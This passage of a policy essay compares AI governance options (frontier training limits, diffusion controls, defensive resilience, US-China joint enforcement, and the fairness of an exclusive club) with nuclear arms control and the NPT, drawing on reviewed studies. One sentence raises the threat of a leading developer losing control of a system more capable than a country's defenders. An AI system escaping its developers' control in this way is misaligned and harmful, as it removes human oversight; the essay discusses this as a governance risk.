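Other AI developers gain capabilities from the leading ones through published methods, distillation and open weights. According to Hatz's review, the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. If a limit stops leading developers from creating a capability, they can't pass it on, so limits on frontier AI also slow the spread of capabilities in a way that SALT and START never did.

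The size of this effect is uncertain. China's best open models are about two years closer to the frontier than would be expected from its shortage of computing power alone. If American methods and outputs explained the whole difference, losing access to them would set Chinese developers back about two years. The actual setback would probably be smaller, since they have developed important methods themselves.

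The effect also depends on what the limit covers. If companies may train more capable models but have to delay their release, followers will have less to copy, but the race inside the laboratories will continue. A limit on training slows both the copying and the race. Neither limit removes weights that are already public or stops old capabilities from getting cheaper, so diffusion controls would still be needed.

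Diffusion controls can in turn make frontier limits easier to accept. A leader can pause for at most the length of its lead before others catch up, so a lead of eighteen months rather than six allows a pause three times as long. The philosopher Toby Ord, in one of the studies Hatz reviews, doubts that secrecy alone could provide this time. He argues that even with security like that of the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, important ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work.

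The case for combining the two kinds of rule is stronger in AI than it was for nuclear weapons, but for a different reason. Arms control and nonproliferation were both necessary because each did little to solve the problem the other addressed. In AI, each helps with the other's problem, but frontier limits that cover only the leaders can fail completely if followers can continue on their own.

### Can defence replace both?

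Supporters of resilience would put less effort into holding AI back and more into reducing the harm it can do. Helen Toner's "adaptation buffer" is one version of this approach. The measures include repairing software, making power grids and other infrastructure harder to disrupt, and stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic.

Resilience has a practical advantage over every other position, because a country can begin without a treaty or a method of verification. It also works regardless of who the attacker is or how they got the model. A hospital that can run without its computer network is safer from both criminals with a downloaded model and a foreign army.

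The main objection is that some attacks are much easier to carry out than to defend against. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is true of biological weapons and of attacks on critical infrastructure, where an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. Defences also take time to build. If a country needs three years to replace vulnerable equipment, and followers cross the threshold after two and a half, the country will be exposed for six months. In the table above, either kind of rule would close that gap.

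Resilience works better alongside controls than as a replacement for them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution to misuse and that its purpose is partly to give governments time to prepare. The disagreement is about whether the time gained justifies the burdens the controls impose. Even a very resilient country would have little protection if a leading developer lost control of a system more capable than the country's defenders, a danger that does not depend on diffusion.

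### Would Washington and Beijing enforce the rules together?

Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers cooperated on the NPT because each came to see even its allies' nuclear weapons as a problem. The United States and China have some reason to see dangerous AI the same way, since hackers or terrorists with a capable model could attack either country. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Washington cooperated with both Moscow and Beijing on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of self-preservation. They think China might secure its AI chips more carefully if the United States treated its own chips like fissile material.

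Washington has already acted against AI hacking with its June 2026 order to Anthropic, and Beijing has done so separately with its draft export controls. Together they could probably stop most newcomers, because the United States and its allies dominate the supply of advanced chips and Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models. O'Keefe's coalition of American allies would lack China's influence over open-weight models, and O'Keefe concedes that the coalition would be seriously weaker if China built its own chip industry and remained outside.

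But in AI, China is also the main target of American diffusion controls. When the superpowers drafted the NPT, neither was trying to keep the other from enriching uranium. With its chip controls, the United States treats China as the newcomer, so China is an unlikely partner in enforcing them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the September 2026 talks left the subject out.

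Joint rules would also burden China and the United States unequally. China would give up more under a ban on releasing capable open-weight models, and the United States would give up more under a cap on frontier AI. In principle, China could accept the ban in exchange for the cap, and perhaps for looser US chip controls. But the United States would then be helping its closest competitor in return for restraint it could only partly verify.

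Neither government has moved far towards limiting its own developers. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that their dialogue contains no commitment to slow development. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) attributes Trump's reluctance to add guardrails to his wish to preserve American leadership. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean. For now, cooperation against hackers and makers of biological weapons looks much more feasible than a common limit on development, since neither government has to give up its competitive position.

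### The objection to a club

A rule that lets a few countries build advanced AI while denying it to others would divide the world as the NPT did. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that their plan probably cannot avoid this. The division could be harder on the excluded countries in AI, because a country without nuclear weapons can still have nuclear electricity, while one without advanced AI may lose much of the economic benefit along with the danger.

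The usual answer is to share the benefits. O'Keefe suggests subsidised access to frontier models, computing capacity to run them, help with adapting them to local needs, or cash. The recipients would help write the terms, partly because some in the Global South think the IAEA's similar programmes have fallen short. But sharing can also help recipients catch up. A country that receives chips or weights could keep them and leave the agreement. Even API access allows distillation, whereas a country that buys electricity from a foreign-owned reactor does not learn how to enrich uranium.

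A country excluded from an American-led group can also now seek better terms from Beijing, as India once did from competing nuclear suppliers. NIPP recounts that China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, promising international cooperation and shared technology. A club that included both the United States and China would remove most of that choice, making its controls more effective but also strengthening the complaint against it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) openly proposes an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

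A common ceiling would be fairer in principle, but MIRI's plan would give the United States and China special powers. They would initially be the only members of the executive council, which would decide unanimously and could veto the technical body's decisions. Permitted training runs above the reporting threshold would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The plan would also preserve access to current applications, so companies with models trained far above the ceiling could presumably keep running them while nobody else could train an equivalent. Pakistan objects to a similar imbalance in a fissile material cut-off that ignores existing stocks.

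The objection is strongest against broad limits on chips or general-purpose models, because those affect a country's whole economy. It is weaker against controls on a narrow ability, such as designing pathogens, that very few people need for legitimate work. Hendrycks and colleagues would let companies give verified virologists access to such abilities while refusing it to anonymous users. If every government applied the same test, access would depend on who the user is rather than which country they are in.

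Membership could also depend on conduct instead of a cut-off date. Any country that met the security standards could then join, which would avoid the problem India has under the NPT, where it can't join as a nuclear-weapon state because it first tested a device after the cut-off. But each new member would be another place from which model weights could leak.
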